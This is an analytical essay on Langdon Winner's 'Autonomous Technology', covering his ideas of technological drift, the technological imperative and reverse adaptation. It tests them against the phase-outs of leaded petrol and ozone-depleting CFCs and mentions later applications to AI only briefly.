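# Langdon Winner on losing control of technology, and what later writers made of it for AI

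## Winner's question and where it came from

Langdon Winner is an American political theorist who has long studied the politics of technology. In his first book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he examined the idea that technology has escaped human control. He traced it through a century and a half of fiction, philosophy and social science, and tried to work out how much truth there was in it.

It seems odd that people could lose control of technology, since they design machines, build them, own them and can usually switch them off. People normally lose control of a thing because someone else takes it, as when one army takes a city from another or shareholders push a founder out of a company. No such rival is waiting to take control of technology, unless machines have wills of their own, and Winner did not think they had. The puzzle is how people can lose control of things they made when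 nobody takes control from them.

In outline, Winner answers that people come to need technical systems, adjust their own aims to suit what the systems can do (he calls this reverse adaptation), and lose track of how the systems work. People can lose control in this way without any machine rebelling. Much later, the writer Adam Elkus discussed this argument alongside current fears about artificial intelligence in the essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019). Elkus's phrase "technological control problem" refers to the question of what it means for people to control technology and why they may fail. Winner's own terms are "autonomous technology" and "technology-out-of-control".

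### Berkeley and after

Winner earned all his degrees in political science at the University of California at Berkeley, finishing with a doctorate in 1973. The preface to the book describes a university that had defined itself as a "vast research, training, and social service mechanism", for reasons its leaders considered progressive. During the 1960s, disputes over civil rights, Vietnam, racism and militarism reached the university, and the model broke down. It was a lucky place to study political theory. Winner recalls that lectures on Thucydides, Hobbes or Marx always seemed to fit the dilemma at hand.

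Winner traces the book's theme to one speech by Mario Savio, a leader of the Free Speech Movement, the student campaign for political rights on the campus. In December 1964, in *Mario Savio's speech before the FSM sit-in*, Savio (1964) talked of a time when "the operation of the machine" becomes so odious that people can no longer take part in it, even passively, and must put their bodies on the gears and levers to make it stop. The archive's editors complain that people have quoted these lines out of context ever since, because the earlier part of the speech dealt with failed negotiations and the administration's reprisals.

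The machine in Savio's speech had people who ran it and people who owned it, and the students could address their demands to them. Winner also heard a contradiction in the speech that took him years to spell out: one may have to oppose an institution and struggle to change it while feeling considerable affection for it. Much of the book concerns arrangements that people depend on and are often fond of, and where it is far from clear who should receive their demands.

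The "technology assessment" movement of the late 1960s was a quieter influence on Winner, who looked back on it in a prize lecture, *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021). The movement's backers wanted experts to study new technologies early and advise on how to steer them. The American academies of science and engineering published reports in favor of the idea in 1969, and Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Winner found this exciting but, as a self-described political radical, also conventional and technocratic. He wanted the discussion to include ordinary citizens, as well as the harsher critics of technological society whom the experts tended to leave out.

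Winner shows the same impatience in the book's introduction. He complains that social scientists link some Technology X to social changes A, B and C, observe that it could do astounding good or evil, and then leave mankind to decide which. "Poor mankind," he adds. He thought people had enough data but lacked any settled way of thinking about what it was for.

Winner continued this line of work in his later career. He has taught for decades at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, and in 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its Bernal Prize, a career award. Gallagher (2020), in *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, quotes him on a "consistent lifelong goal of fostering democratic perspectives" in the design and use of technologies. That goal matters for reading the 1977 book, which can easily be mistaken for pure gloom.

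### What "technology" and "autonomous" mean

Winner thought the word "technology" was part of the trouble. An unabridged Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. The 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. By the 1970s even this was too narrow, since some of the most intriguing new technologies worked on people's states of mind. The word had once been precise and unimportant, but it now covered nearly everything and risked losing its meaning.

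Winner defined four terms for his own use, without trying to dictate how others used them. *Apparatus* means physical devices, such as tools, machines, appliances, weapons and gadgets. *Technique* means the skills, methods, procedures and routines people use to get tasks done. *Organization* means rational, productive social arrangements, such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams. *Network* means large systems that link people and apparatus over great distances. In the telephone system of his day, the handset was apparatus, the operator's routine was technique, the telephone company was an organization, and the national system of lines, exchanges and staff was a network.

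These distinctions matter because the claim that technology is out of control sounds silly if it refers to a handset, but much less so if it refers to a company or a national network. People are among the working parts of these larger arrangements, and every one of them can do a job competently while nobody directs the whole.

"Autonomous technology" is Winner's general label for every idea or observation that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". Agency here means the capacity to choose ends and to direct what happens towards them. A person can use the label without sharing any of the beliefs it covers. Winner sorts these beliefs roughly into three groups. Some writers have in mind a process in which an expanding scientific technology gradually transforms the human world. Others point to large technical systems that appear to grow by themselves, beyond anyone's intervention.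 A third group is concerned with individuals, who are dwarfed by a complex apparatus that they must use to survive. These complaints are quite different, and someone who feels helpless before the tax office's computers may have no opinion about the general course of history.

The word "autonomous" comes from moral and political thought, where it means governing oneself and obeying no external law. The philosopher Immanuel Kant used it to describe a will that follows moral laws it gives itself, and contrasted it with "heteronomy", the rule of the will by something outside it. If technology is autonomous, it escapes some external law, and the only plausible candidate for that law is human will. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul, from whom Winner took the term most directly, concluded, "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." On this view, control is a fixed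 quantity, so people lose whatever control technology gains. Winner attributes this view to Ellul without committing himself to it, though he says at the end of his first chapter that autonomous technology is the question of human autonomy "held up to a different light".

### A symptom to diagnose

Winner readily admits that the idea of technology escaping human control is, on the surface, "patently bizarre". It caught his attention because otherwise level-headed people kept asserting it, even though it could hardly be true as they put it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilization had gone far beyond any control by human forces, and suggested thinking of it as a biological process. The biologist René Dubos held that technology could not in theory escape human control, but that in practice it was following an essentially independent course.

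The political theorist George Kateb put the claim that technology is out of control down to fear of machinery, and scoffed at the notion that machines would develop a will and turn their makers into servants. Winner treats the claim more as a doctor treats a complaint. He calls it a "symptom" and writes that one can move from "symptomology" towards a diagnosis. A patient who reports a great weight on the chest is probably right that something is wrong, even though there is no weight.

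His diagnosis starts from the expectations that people bring to technology. People find it alarming that technology is out of control, but not that the weather is, because they think they ought to be in charge of technology. Winner argues that Western culture has long held this expectation about nature as well as tools. His main example is Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who around 1600 drew up the program for modern experimental science. Bacon ranked three ambitions. He considered it vulgar to seek power within one's own country, more dignified but no less greedy to extend one's country's power over other peoples, and noble to extend the power of the human race over the universe. The desire to rule thus passed from politics into science without changing its character.

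Winner finds that people think of control over technology as a master's rule over slaves. Aristotle had classed both slaves and tools as instruments, and remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Political thinkers also understand power in other ways, such as participation or authority based on consent, but Winner finds that people rarely think about technology in these terms. This helps explain why the reports of lost control sound so wild, since people whose only model of control is absolute mastery will describe anything less as a revolt.

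Underneath the dream of mastery he finds three beliefs, each of them close to common sense:

- people know best what they themselves have made;
- the things people make are under their firm control;
- technology is neutral, a means to an end, and does good or harm according to how people use it.

Against the first belief, that makers understand what they make, Winner points to specialization. Each person understands only a tiny part of the technology they depend on, and experts are as ignorant as anyone else outside their own fields. Most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down. This is true, but it does not quite answer the belief, because the engineers who design a turbine still understand it. Winner concedes that his question is ambiguous and takes it to be about a single individual faced with the whole range of technologies. He shows that knowledge of technology is scattered,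 but he needs a separate argument later in the book to show that this prevents control.

Winner collects several kinds of testimony about the second belief. Weapons programs, freeways and power networks seem to expand under their own momentum. Innovation has consequences that nobody intended. Some systems respond only to their own internal requirements, and outsiders cannot influence them. Winner also notes that the people who run large systems share the worry. They responded with an interest in cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, and an obsession with "command and control", which amounted to adding another layer of sophisticated technology to manage the existing ones.

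The belief Winner attacks hardest is that technology is neutral. He argues that technologies shape the part of life where people apply them, favoring some ends and destroying others, and he asks who would call industrial technologies neutral toward the highest ideals of medieval society. He also argues that large systems fail at the tasks people built them for, and he calls such systems "tools without handles." His example is Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, a distinguished technocrat who discovered that mammoth technical systems could not win a war.

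Winner calls the second group "depositions", and the legal term is about right, because they show that many observers, some of them in a position to know, say similar things. He offers no measurements, and he admits that readers who feel well served by technical systems will find little use in these observations. He adds that every bureaucrat and expert he had met complained of having no real power. That is suggestive, but officials have their own reasons to complain.

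### Four earlier accounts of lost control

The main writers Winner drew on agree that people have put their powers into technical systems, and that these powers now confront them as something foreign. They disagree about whether anyone is in charge of the result.

Karl Marx thought that people at their best make themselves through work, using tools to extend their abilities and shape nature to their purposes. Under capitalism, however, workers put their effort into products that belong to someone else, so the more they make, the poorer and weaker they become relative to the things they have made. The factory also reverses the relation between person and tool, because the machinery sets the motions and the worker becomes its "mere living appendage". Marx described the system of machines as "a mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories", which Winner regards as more than rhetoric.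 He credits Marx with what amounts to the first coherent theory of autonomous technology.

Winner also warns against making too much of Marx's image of the monstrous machine. In Marx's account, mastery has moved to a small class, the capitalists, rather than disappeared, and factory workers see that class's power as the power of the machine. A revolution that put production under the workers' common control would therefore end the illusion that the machine is in charge.

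There is no master in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" (Winner places it in the 1920s). It describes a civilization deep underground where one vast Machine supplies every need, bringing people things so they don't have to go and get them. They see and hear each other only through the Machine, which leaves out the nuances of expression and gives an idea of a person "good enough for all practical purposes". Their bodies and minds have shrunk. A young man, Kuno, crawls up to the surface and returns to tell the others that they are dying and that the only thing really alive down there is the Machine.

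Winner values Forster's story for the kind of danger it depicts. The Machine is beneficent, and no ruling class profits from it. People are in its power because they cannot breathe, eat or talk without it and, worse, because they can no longer conceive of living otherwise. The woman in the story does not notice the Machine's hum because she has heard it since birth. A short story is not evidence about real societies, but this one shows that total dependence and total loss of control can occur together without a villain, and that the people affected might be quite content.

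Ellul turned the same picture into a social theory in *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964, which Winner calls his own starting point more than any other single work. It is about what Ellul called *la technique*, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", in every field of human activity. The definition covers propaganda and office management as well as engines. Ellul held that technique now follows its own laws. In his view, an elite may be at the top of the system, with what Winner calls a comfortable seat for the ride, but any elite in that position would have to take the same course.

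Critics objected that Ellul wrote of technique as though it were a person, one that pursues a course, makes demands and tolerates no judgment. Winner replies first that social scientists do much the same with "society" and "bureaucracy" and could hardly write without such words, which seems right. His second reply is that the personification is Ellul's point. People have put so much of their lives into their methods and machines, and have reshaped themselves so far to fit, that technique has become humanlike because people have become like it. This reply is less satisfactory. It explains why Ellul chose the metaphor, but it does not support his thesis or explain what compels the elite to take the one course open to it. Winner seems aware of this gap, since he describes Ellul's formulations as idiosyncratic and often flawed.

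The economist John Kenneth Galbraith came nearer to supplying the missing part. "We are becoming the servants in thought, as in action, of the machine", he warned in *The New Industrial State*, and by the machine he meant the system of large industrial corporations. He argued that advanced production takes a long time, ties up a great deal of capital, commits resources in ways that are hard to undo, and needs specialists and an elaborate organization to coordinate them. A firm therefore cannot wait to see what the market will want in several years. It has to plan, and to plan successfully it must control whatever might upset the plan, including its supplies, its prices, customer demand and, where it can, government policy.

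Galbraith called the people who do this planning the "technostructure", meaning everyone in the firm who contributes specialized knowledge to group decisions. They need not be greedy for power. They seek control because the work goes badly without it, and if they did not, a similar group in a rival company would. The result is what he called a "revised sequence", in which firms first settle what they can produce and then see to it that people want it. In the textbook sequence, consumers and citizens decide what they want and firms find the means to supply it.

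This gave Winner an example of servant and master changing places without any mystical cause. He was less impressed by Galbraith's solution. Galbraith had shown that every group with social power now worked for the industrial system or depended on it, yet he turned to scientists and educators to defend other values, although by his own account they were in the same position. Winner also questioned the diagnosis, suggesting that the technostructure might govern only because owners and financiers allowed it to, within limits that everyone understood and nobody had to state. He said he could not settle this.

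### Captives of other men

That doubt is the main objection to the whole approach, and Winner had met a blunter form of it early in the book. The physicist Ralph Lapp had written that the United States had so institutionalized its arms-making that there was grave doubt it could control the apparatus. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, rejected theories in which people become the captives of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970). He thought the task was to identify the top decision-makers and their methods of control.

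Melman was claiming that there are captors and that they can be named. He also thought that believing in a runaway weapons system is self-defeating, because it leaves people with nothing they can do. Winner himself gives an example that lends this some weight, since it shows how the idea that nobody is in control can appeal to people who were. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse, but he is struck by how willingly readers accepted it.

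Winner replies that criticisms like Melman's make very good sense. He concedes that his own approach is one-sided, that it leaves out much that is important in political life, and that ideas of this kind have sometimes been associated with antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He defends it by arguing that the more obvious ways of talking about politics and technology miss some significant questions, and that one way to see them is to start from the most lurid version of the problem and work back. Later he notes that liberal social scientists and Marxists alike ask "Who governs?" He wants to ask "What governs?" as well, because there may be conditions and requirements that determine how a technological society operates, whoever holds office in it.

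This is a reasonable defense of a method, but it does not show that Melman was wrong about the Pentagon, and Winner does not claim that it does. The two views do lead to different predictions. If people are captives only of other people, new leaders with different aims should be able to change the system's course. If Winner is right about a given system, new leaders will do much the same things as their predecessors, and for the same reasons. Mixed cases are also likely, in which leaders profit a great deal from a course they could not have changed much.

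Winner refuses to give a single answer to whether technology is out of control, because he thinks a reasonable answer is possible only for particular versions of the claim, some of which are more substantial than others. The stronger versions all need an account of how a working technology could constrain the people in charge of it, whoever they are.

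## How a society comes to need a technology (1977)

Winner gives two accounts of how a society comes to need a technology in the second chapter of the book. In the first, technological drift, innovations produce many effects that nobody chose, and these accumulate as people put up with them. In the second, the technological imperative, a technology works only if many other things are in place, and the people who rely on it have to supply them all.

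Winner illustrates the difference between choosing a technology and adapting to its effects with a case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. The Skolts, a community of reindeer herders in northern Finland, took up the snowmobile to make herding faster. Some adapted well. Others became unemployed, which was new to their culture, or swallowed their pride and worked for wages. Households came to need telephones, chain saws and washing machines, but could get them only if the herder had managed the change successfully. A society of rough equals very quickly became a hierarchy. Winner remarks that the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing, and yet they "never knew what hit them". They had chosen the snowmobile but only adapted to the hierarchy that followed, and he thinks that talk of technological choice keeps confusing choice with adaptation.

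### Technological drift

Winner prefers the word "drift" to "determinism", which suggests a process that follows a law to a fixed end. He sees many innovations developing in different directions, with outcomes nobody can name in advance. People develop each technology for a narrow purpose, but the technologies then affect one another in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Short of a disaster, hardly anyone has the means to regulate the combined effects. Each user still controls a particular device, but a motorist who can steer a car, for example, has no control over the traffic jam.

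This is a problem for the usual American theory of democracy, in which people notice their interests, organize around them and bargain with other groups. People caught in drift often don't know that their interests are at stake until the change has happened. By then they can ask for compensation but not for a different outcome. Winner proposes adding this "barndoor closure" to the time-honored practices of American politics, alongside the pork barrel. The British writer David Collingridge later built a well-known dilemma on the same problem of timing.

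Some effects of a technology are impossible to foresee. Winner is impatient with writers who treat this as a modern problem, and quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned about 2,600 years ago that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. The philosopher Hannah Arendt explains that an action sets off reactions in other people, and each reaction starts a new process, so the consequences have no natural end. Inventions are a clear example, because their effects depend on uses that other people have yet to think of. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, had no idea what people would later do with computers.

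But Winner says people could have foreseen and avoided many of the ills they call unintended consequences, including pollution, unemployment and congested cities. Cities grew noisier year by year, for instance, and it would have taken no great insight to limit the noise before it damaged anyone's health.

Lead in petrol is a good test of this distinction, though it is not Winner's own example. American refiners began adding lead compounds in the 1920s to make engines run better. The economists Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say they did so partly because people were ignorant of the dangers. That can only be half right, because lead had been among the best-known causes of occupational disease since Roman times (*Ethyl lead gas history*). In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions, according to the Gulf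 Times report *Leaded petrol runs out of gas century after first*. The evidence that exhaust fumes harmed children's intelligence and raised adults' blood pressure came decades later. So people in the 1920s could not have predicted all the harm, but they had ample reason to look for it. By the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

Winner describes unintended consequences like these as "not not intended". He means that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. The refiners did not set out to poison anyone, but they did not set out to avoid it either.

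Winner adds that people know from long experience that a new technology will do more than its makers had in mind, and they count on it. If every invention had done only what its inventor planned, the world would be much poorer. So people welcome the good surprises as progress and put up with the bad ones in return. On this view, a society willingly commits itself to a process whose results it does not choose but must live with. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism" and says that it serves people as long as they don't demand to know the outcomes too early. For example, children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to study its effects on them.

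The paradox explains why drift can continue among people who are neither stupid nor coerced. But it depends heavily on Winner's claim that "we" have made this bargain. The people who gain from an innovation are often not the people who have to live with its effects, and the second group may never have accepted anything. His evidence for a tacit agreement comes mostly from the writings of industrialists, planners and experts. Someone who shared Melman's views would say that the bargain had identifiable beneficiaries and that most of those who agreed to it were among them.

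### Why more research would not cure drift

The experts' remedy was technology assessment, which Winner sums up as "empiricism plus renewed diligence" and compares to putting an alarm clock under the pillow. Citizens were to supply the diligence by organizing once studies showed that they stood to lose. A National Academy of Sciences panel that included the economist Herbert Simon noted that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technological trend, and the panel wanted to create constituencies to make that case.

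Winner doubts this for several reasons. Research cannot supply information that does not exist yet, and when an effect depends on choices people have still to make, they can only learn what it is by living through it. People could have foreseen other effects from the information they had, but nobody had the task of acting on it, and anyone who proposed limits broke what Winner calls a taboo. Even the panel insisted that it had no wish to "curb or restrain" technology, and that the benefits of technical advance vastly outweighed the injuries. Winner considers this a ritual oath that critics must swear before they may go on. An inquiry that starts from this position is unlikely to recommend many limits.

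These doubts are fair, but they leave out the many effects that nobody sees at first but that a determined study can find. One example is the damage to the ozone layer, which scientists predicted by calculation before anyone had observed a hole.

### The technological imperative

Drift concerns what follows from a technology, but Winner argues that some changes are better understood as what a technology requires. He writes that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". The imperative is just the list of things that have to be in place before an instrument will work.

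Winner argues that once people choose a means to some result, they must supply everything it needs to operate, and everything those things need in turn, which he calls "the entire set of means to the means". If they ignore a technical requirement, the device does nothing or does the wrong thing, much as breaking the rules of logic leads to an absurd conclusion.

Winner divides a technology's requirements into two kinds, though he grants that the line between them is sometimes hard to draw. Instrumental requirements are the other devices, skills and organizations a technology needs in order to work. A telephone is useless without exchanges and people who can maintain them, and the exchanges would have no purpose without telephones. Winner calls this mutual need a "chain of reciprocal dependency". Economic requirements are resources such as energy, materials, labor and information. A new technology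 can make something scarce that nobody had thought of as a resource. Hearts, for example, became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them.

The historian David Landes described such a chain in the industrial revolution, and Winner quotes him at length. Textile machinery needed energy, so it created a demand for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam power allowed factories to gather in cities, whose mills, water pipes and sewers used still more iron. All these goods had to be transported, which made it worth building railroads and steamships, and these needed iron and fuel too. At each step somebody was solving a practical problem that the previous solution had created.

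Countries that industrialized later often met a technology's requirements before they had the technology. Their governments studied what rich countries had and began rearranging their own societies to match, so in a sense, Winner writes, the effects came before the cause. The economist W. W. Rostow wrote that the warm family ties of traditional societies "must give way" to impersonal systems that judge people by how well they perform specialized functions. Winner italicizes each "must" in the passage.

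That word also shows how a technical requirement becomes a moral one. If people depend on electricity for heat, light and food, a power failure means discomfort, and for some of them death. Winner says that anyone who opposes a new power station can therefore only appear malicious, stupid or mad, rather than simply of a different opinion. The imperative that we need electricity, and so must build as many power plants as it takes, has become a standard for judging who is rational, and this ends the discussion.

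That last step, which Winner reports rather than defends, mistakenly treats a need for electricity as a need for however much people demand. A hospital cannot do without power, but that does not make every further use equally necessary. What a society needs may be fixed for a long time while how much it needs is still open to argument. If Galbraith was right that firms make people want what firms can produce, then suppliers also partly determine the amount.

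### The car, link by link

Winner says that tracing everything the car requires would be a staggering chore, and he names manufacture, repair, fuel and highways. Some of these dependencies would be much harder to give up than others.

The engine needs fuel of a certain quality. Octane measures how well petrol resists burning too early in the cylinder. High-octane petrol lets manufacturers build more powerful engines, and Newell and Rogers note that a car designed for it runs badly on anything lower. For decades, lead was the cheapest way to raise octane, and some older engines also needed a little of it to protect their valves. A motorist who didn't meet these needs would have ended up with a sluggish or damaged engine.

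The fuel needs refineries, and a refiner that wants high octane without lead has to change its process. It can run existing equipment harder for a while, but eventually it must buy new equipment. Around 1980, about 60 percent of refineries in the United States counted as small, and many of these lacked the more sophisticated machinery. Giving up lead required refiners to invest capital, and it put some small firms out of business.

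Drivers then need somewhere to buy the fuel. Nobody will buy a car that runs only on unleaded petrol if no filling station sells it, and no station has reason to stock it before the cars are on the road. No single driver or station owner can resolve this reciprocal dependency. Somebody with authority over both sides has to change them together.

Cars also need roads, which governments pay for and cannot move. A country that gave up cars would write off most of that spending. It would also need another way to deliver food, since trucks use the same roads.

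Finally, widespread car ownership lets employers, builders and shopkeepers put workplaces, houses and stores miles apart, and they do. For a household in such a place, going without a car may mean losing a job or moving house. A person who sells the car anyway bears all the hardship, and the distances remain. Only many people acting together over decades could shorten them, by building differently.

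So the word "dependence" covers very different situations. Changing the fuel costs money, but to change the distances, a society would have to rebuild the places where people live, and no particular office is responsible for deciding to do that.

### Costly to leave, or out of control?

Some of Winner's readers count it as a loss of control when giving up a technology would be very disruptive. Doug Hill, in a 2012 essay for the sociology site The Society Pages, called this "de facto technological autonomy", meaning that people could in theory detach themselves from their technical systems but could not bear the disruption. His example was Japan after the 2011 tsunami, where a minister had described giving up nuclear power as "idealistic but very unrealistic". Japan's last working reactor shut down in September 2013, and the country ran without nuclear power for almost two years, burning imported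 gas and coal instead, which was expensive. But Japan still met its demand for electricity, as one would expect from the imperative.

A technology is not out of control just because it is hard to give up. Plenty of commitments, such as a mortgage or a military alliance, are hard to leave, and people don't usually say that these are out of control. Winner admits that the same logic governs any serious decision in life, and that having a technology is "very much like having a child", except that the conditions are more routine and more extensive. He suggests that technology differs because people do not know the requirements when they make the choice, and may later have to make enormous investments that they never selected and would have preferred to avoid. He adds that he is not claiming that all technological change is like this, and he accepts that some changes are truly voluntary.

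He also says that each of his cases combines an actual process with a disposition to let it continue. If that is right, changing the disposition should sometimes be enough to restore control. People have withdrawn some deeply entrenched technologies since 1977, and those withdrawals test this better than the definition does.

### Leaded petrol

The first push against leaded petrol in the United States came because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Carmakers had begun fitting converters in response to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, starting with the 1975 models. It also required filling stations to offer the fuel and carmakers to build the new cars with inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. One technical requirement had replaced another, and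 the agency had changed the cars and the fuel supply together.

Health evidence then sped up the phase-out of leaded petrol. Newell and Rogers report that lead levels in petrol had fallen about 80 percent by the early 1980s, as drivers replaced old cars and limits on refiners took effect. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits but tightened them instead, from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol in 1982 to 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. A complete ban followed in 1996, by which time almost no lead was left in petrol. Limits on refiners accounted for about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, and new cars for much of the rest.

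Refiners had opposed the rules but later changed their position. Public opinion was firmly against relaxing the limits. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the politics behind the program, firms that had already paid for unleaded capacity also realized that they would lose their advantage if the government excused their rivals from the limits. The EPA made the rules easier on small refiners by letting a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to one that needed more time.

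The expense was modest. The EPA estimated that the 0.1-gram limit would cost $608 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars, and that the benefits from lower blood pressure alone would exceed $5 billion a year. Almost every car had depended on lead for half a century, but the EPA's best estimate of its value to producers was less than two cents a gallon.

It took much longer elsewhere. When the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, drivers in 117 countries were still using it. UNEP's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes technical help, investment in refineries and much resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

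Fifty years passed between the deaths at the Standard Oil refinery and the EPA's first rule on leaded petrol. Governments could have controlled the fuel during that time but mostly did not, so it is a better example of drift than of the imperative.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Winner mentions the propellants in aerosol cans as an issue on which public-spirited scientists might campaign. "One can only wish them well," he writes, but he complains that such efforts treat only the symptoms. These propellants were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers also used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Controlling CFCs turned out to be one of the great successes of environmental policy.

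Scientists warned in the 1970s that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring, far worse than anyone had forecast. Governments agreed to limit CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that by 2009 they had phased out 98 percent of the chemicals the treaty covered.

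Experts differ over why the treaty worked. Solomon and colleagues mention the manageable number of sources, the profitable substitutes and the money that rich countries gave poorer ones, but especially stress the parties' willingness to revise the rules as knowledge improved. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so that producers could not simply move there. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasize the interests of DuPont, the largest producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation promised a better market in new chemicals. DuPont had a quarter of the world market and had identified the leading substitute by 1976, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. This history fits Melman's view, since a few identifiable companies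 and officials could change the course of the industry, and did so when their interests and the evidence changed.

The atmosphere responds slowly. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather, but the NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman told ABC News, in *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels were still as high as in 2000. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization's September bulletin, WMO (2026). Researchers expect a full recovery by the 2070s.

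These two cases refute the claim that a society can never leave a technology it depends on. But they count against Winner less than this suggests, because in both cases people replaced one component and went on driving and using refrigerators. American refiners still had to replace the octane that lead had provided. They got about 40 percent of it from isomerization, a process that rearranges the molecules in petrol, and about a third from other additives. Withdrawal was possible because a substitute fitted the existing chain, a public authority could make everyone change together, and old cars and refrigerators wore out anyway. No comparable substitution would remove the distance between suburbs and jobs that makes people depend on cars.

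Drift also continued within the successful effort to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments therefore had to agree separately in 2016 to reduce HFCs.

The treaty also exempted the use of the banned chemicals as raw materials for making other substances, because other industries depended on them. The exemption rested on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. But the use has grown, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical leakage at 3.6 percent. They estimate that without further measures, these emissions could delay the recovery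 of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

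## How people's aims come to fit their tools (1977)

Winner next claims that people often change their aims to suit whatever technology they have. He calls this reverse adaptation, and defines it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". By contrast, meeting a technology's requirements can be expensive without changing what anyone wants. American drivers in the 1970s, for example, still wanted to get about after refiners changed how they made petrol.

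The sociologist Robert Merton had already remarked, in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes alongside Winner's, that technique turns means into ends and gives know-how "an ultimate value". Winner adds an account of how this happens to individuals and to large organizations. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies Winner's term to people who use AI chatbots and have to fit their purposes to a system they did not design.

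### Using a system and enjoying its products

Winner thinks the use of tools seldom follows the sequence most people picture, in which someone wants a result, compares the ways of getting it, picks one, operates it properly and judges the outcome by what they wanted at the start. A person who puts up a shelf does roughly this. Winner accepts that such cases exist and that every technology starts out with a purpose.

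Winner reserves the word *use* for taking part in the whole sequence, from setting the purpose to enjoying the result. In a large technical system hardly anyone does this. Most people come in only at the end, as consumers, which he calls *utilization*. A family that switches on a lamp gets light, but it did not decide what the power company should aim for, choose between possible designs or run the generators. In a note, Winner calls most talk of "using" such systems a bad linguistic habit that leaves the speaker helpless to deal with the problem at hand.

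Utilization is not in itself a loss of control. Restaurant diners take no part in the cooking, but they can eat elsewhere, and the cook knows it. The passive role becomes a problem when people have no alternative or when the supplier has shaped what they want. Winner argues that both conditions are common in large systems.

Winner thinks people go on wanting, thinking and deciding at every step, and even Ellul held that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. As Winner puts it, neither of them claims that the car drives itself, only that the relation between car and driver is sometimes not what one would expect. But on this view, people's wants have already adapted to the technology by the time they decide anything.

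### How a general aim becomes a particular need

Winner starts from Ellul's idea that once people have very effective means, they tend to treat the ends as settled and argue only about the means. Everyone is in favor of health, comfort and mobility, but hardly anyone asks what these consist of. People then come to define these general aims by the tools they have. The desire to move about becomes the desire for a car, the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket.

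Each of these narrower needs commits people to the whole system behind the instrument. Winner writes that he votes for Consolidated Edison's full range of technical interconnections every time he switches on his electric typewriter. He cannot vote against them and keep typing.

The narrowing matters because it hides other answers. A town that wants its residents to be able to reach the shops could run buses or let shopkeepers open nearer the houses, but if it thinks it has a problem with cars, it will probably build a parking lot. Still, the people who make the narrower demand are often right. A household miles from any job or bus would gain little by reflecting on mobility in general. So this part of reverse adaptation can come about because each household responds sensibly to what is already there, without anyone being foolish or deceived.

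### Efficiency, speed and school tests

Winner also thinks that people carry the standards of technical work into the rest of their lives. Efficiency, meaning the most output from each unit of input, matters on an assembly line. He complains that people now apply it to leisure, learning and conversation too, and that they admire speed for its own sake. His example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and more comprehension. He contrasts them with Nietzsche's advice to take a walk and think over what one has read.

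Winner finds two mechanisms in the literature. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans, thought that modern society demands too much of the ego, the side of the personality that solves problems, measures and keeps control. He called the result "a dictatorship of the ego rather than good government", in which play, fantasy and feeling take second place. The second mechanism is that institutions set up their decisions so that only questions of "how" have any effect, and questions of "why" drop out.

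The institutional mechanism is more convincing than the psychological one because it does not require anyone's character to change. An official may care a great deal about a neighborhood, yet only the traffic figures may affect the decision. Winner supports the psychological claim with little beyond Keniston's work and his own observations. He allows that people might keep the standards of work out of the rest of their lives, but thinks this would take "heroic efforts". That seems overstated, since plenty of engineers do not apply those standards to activities such as reading a novel.

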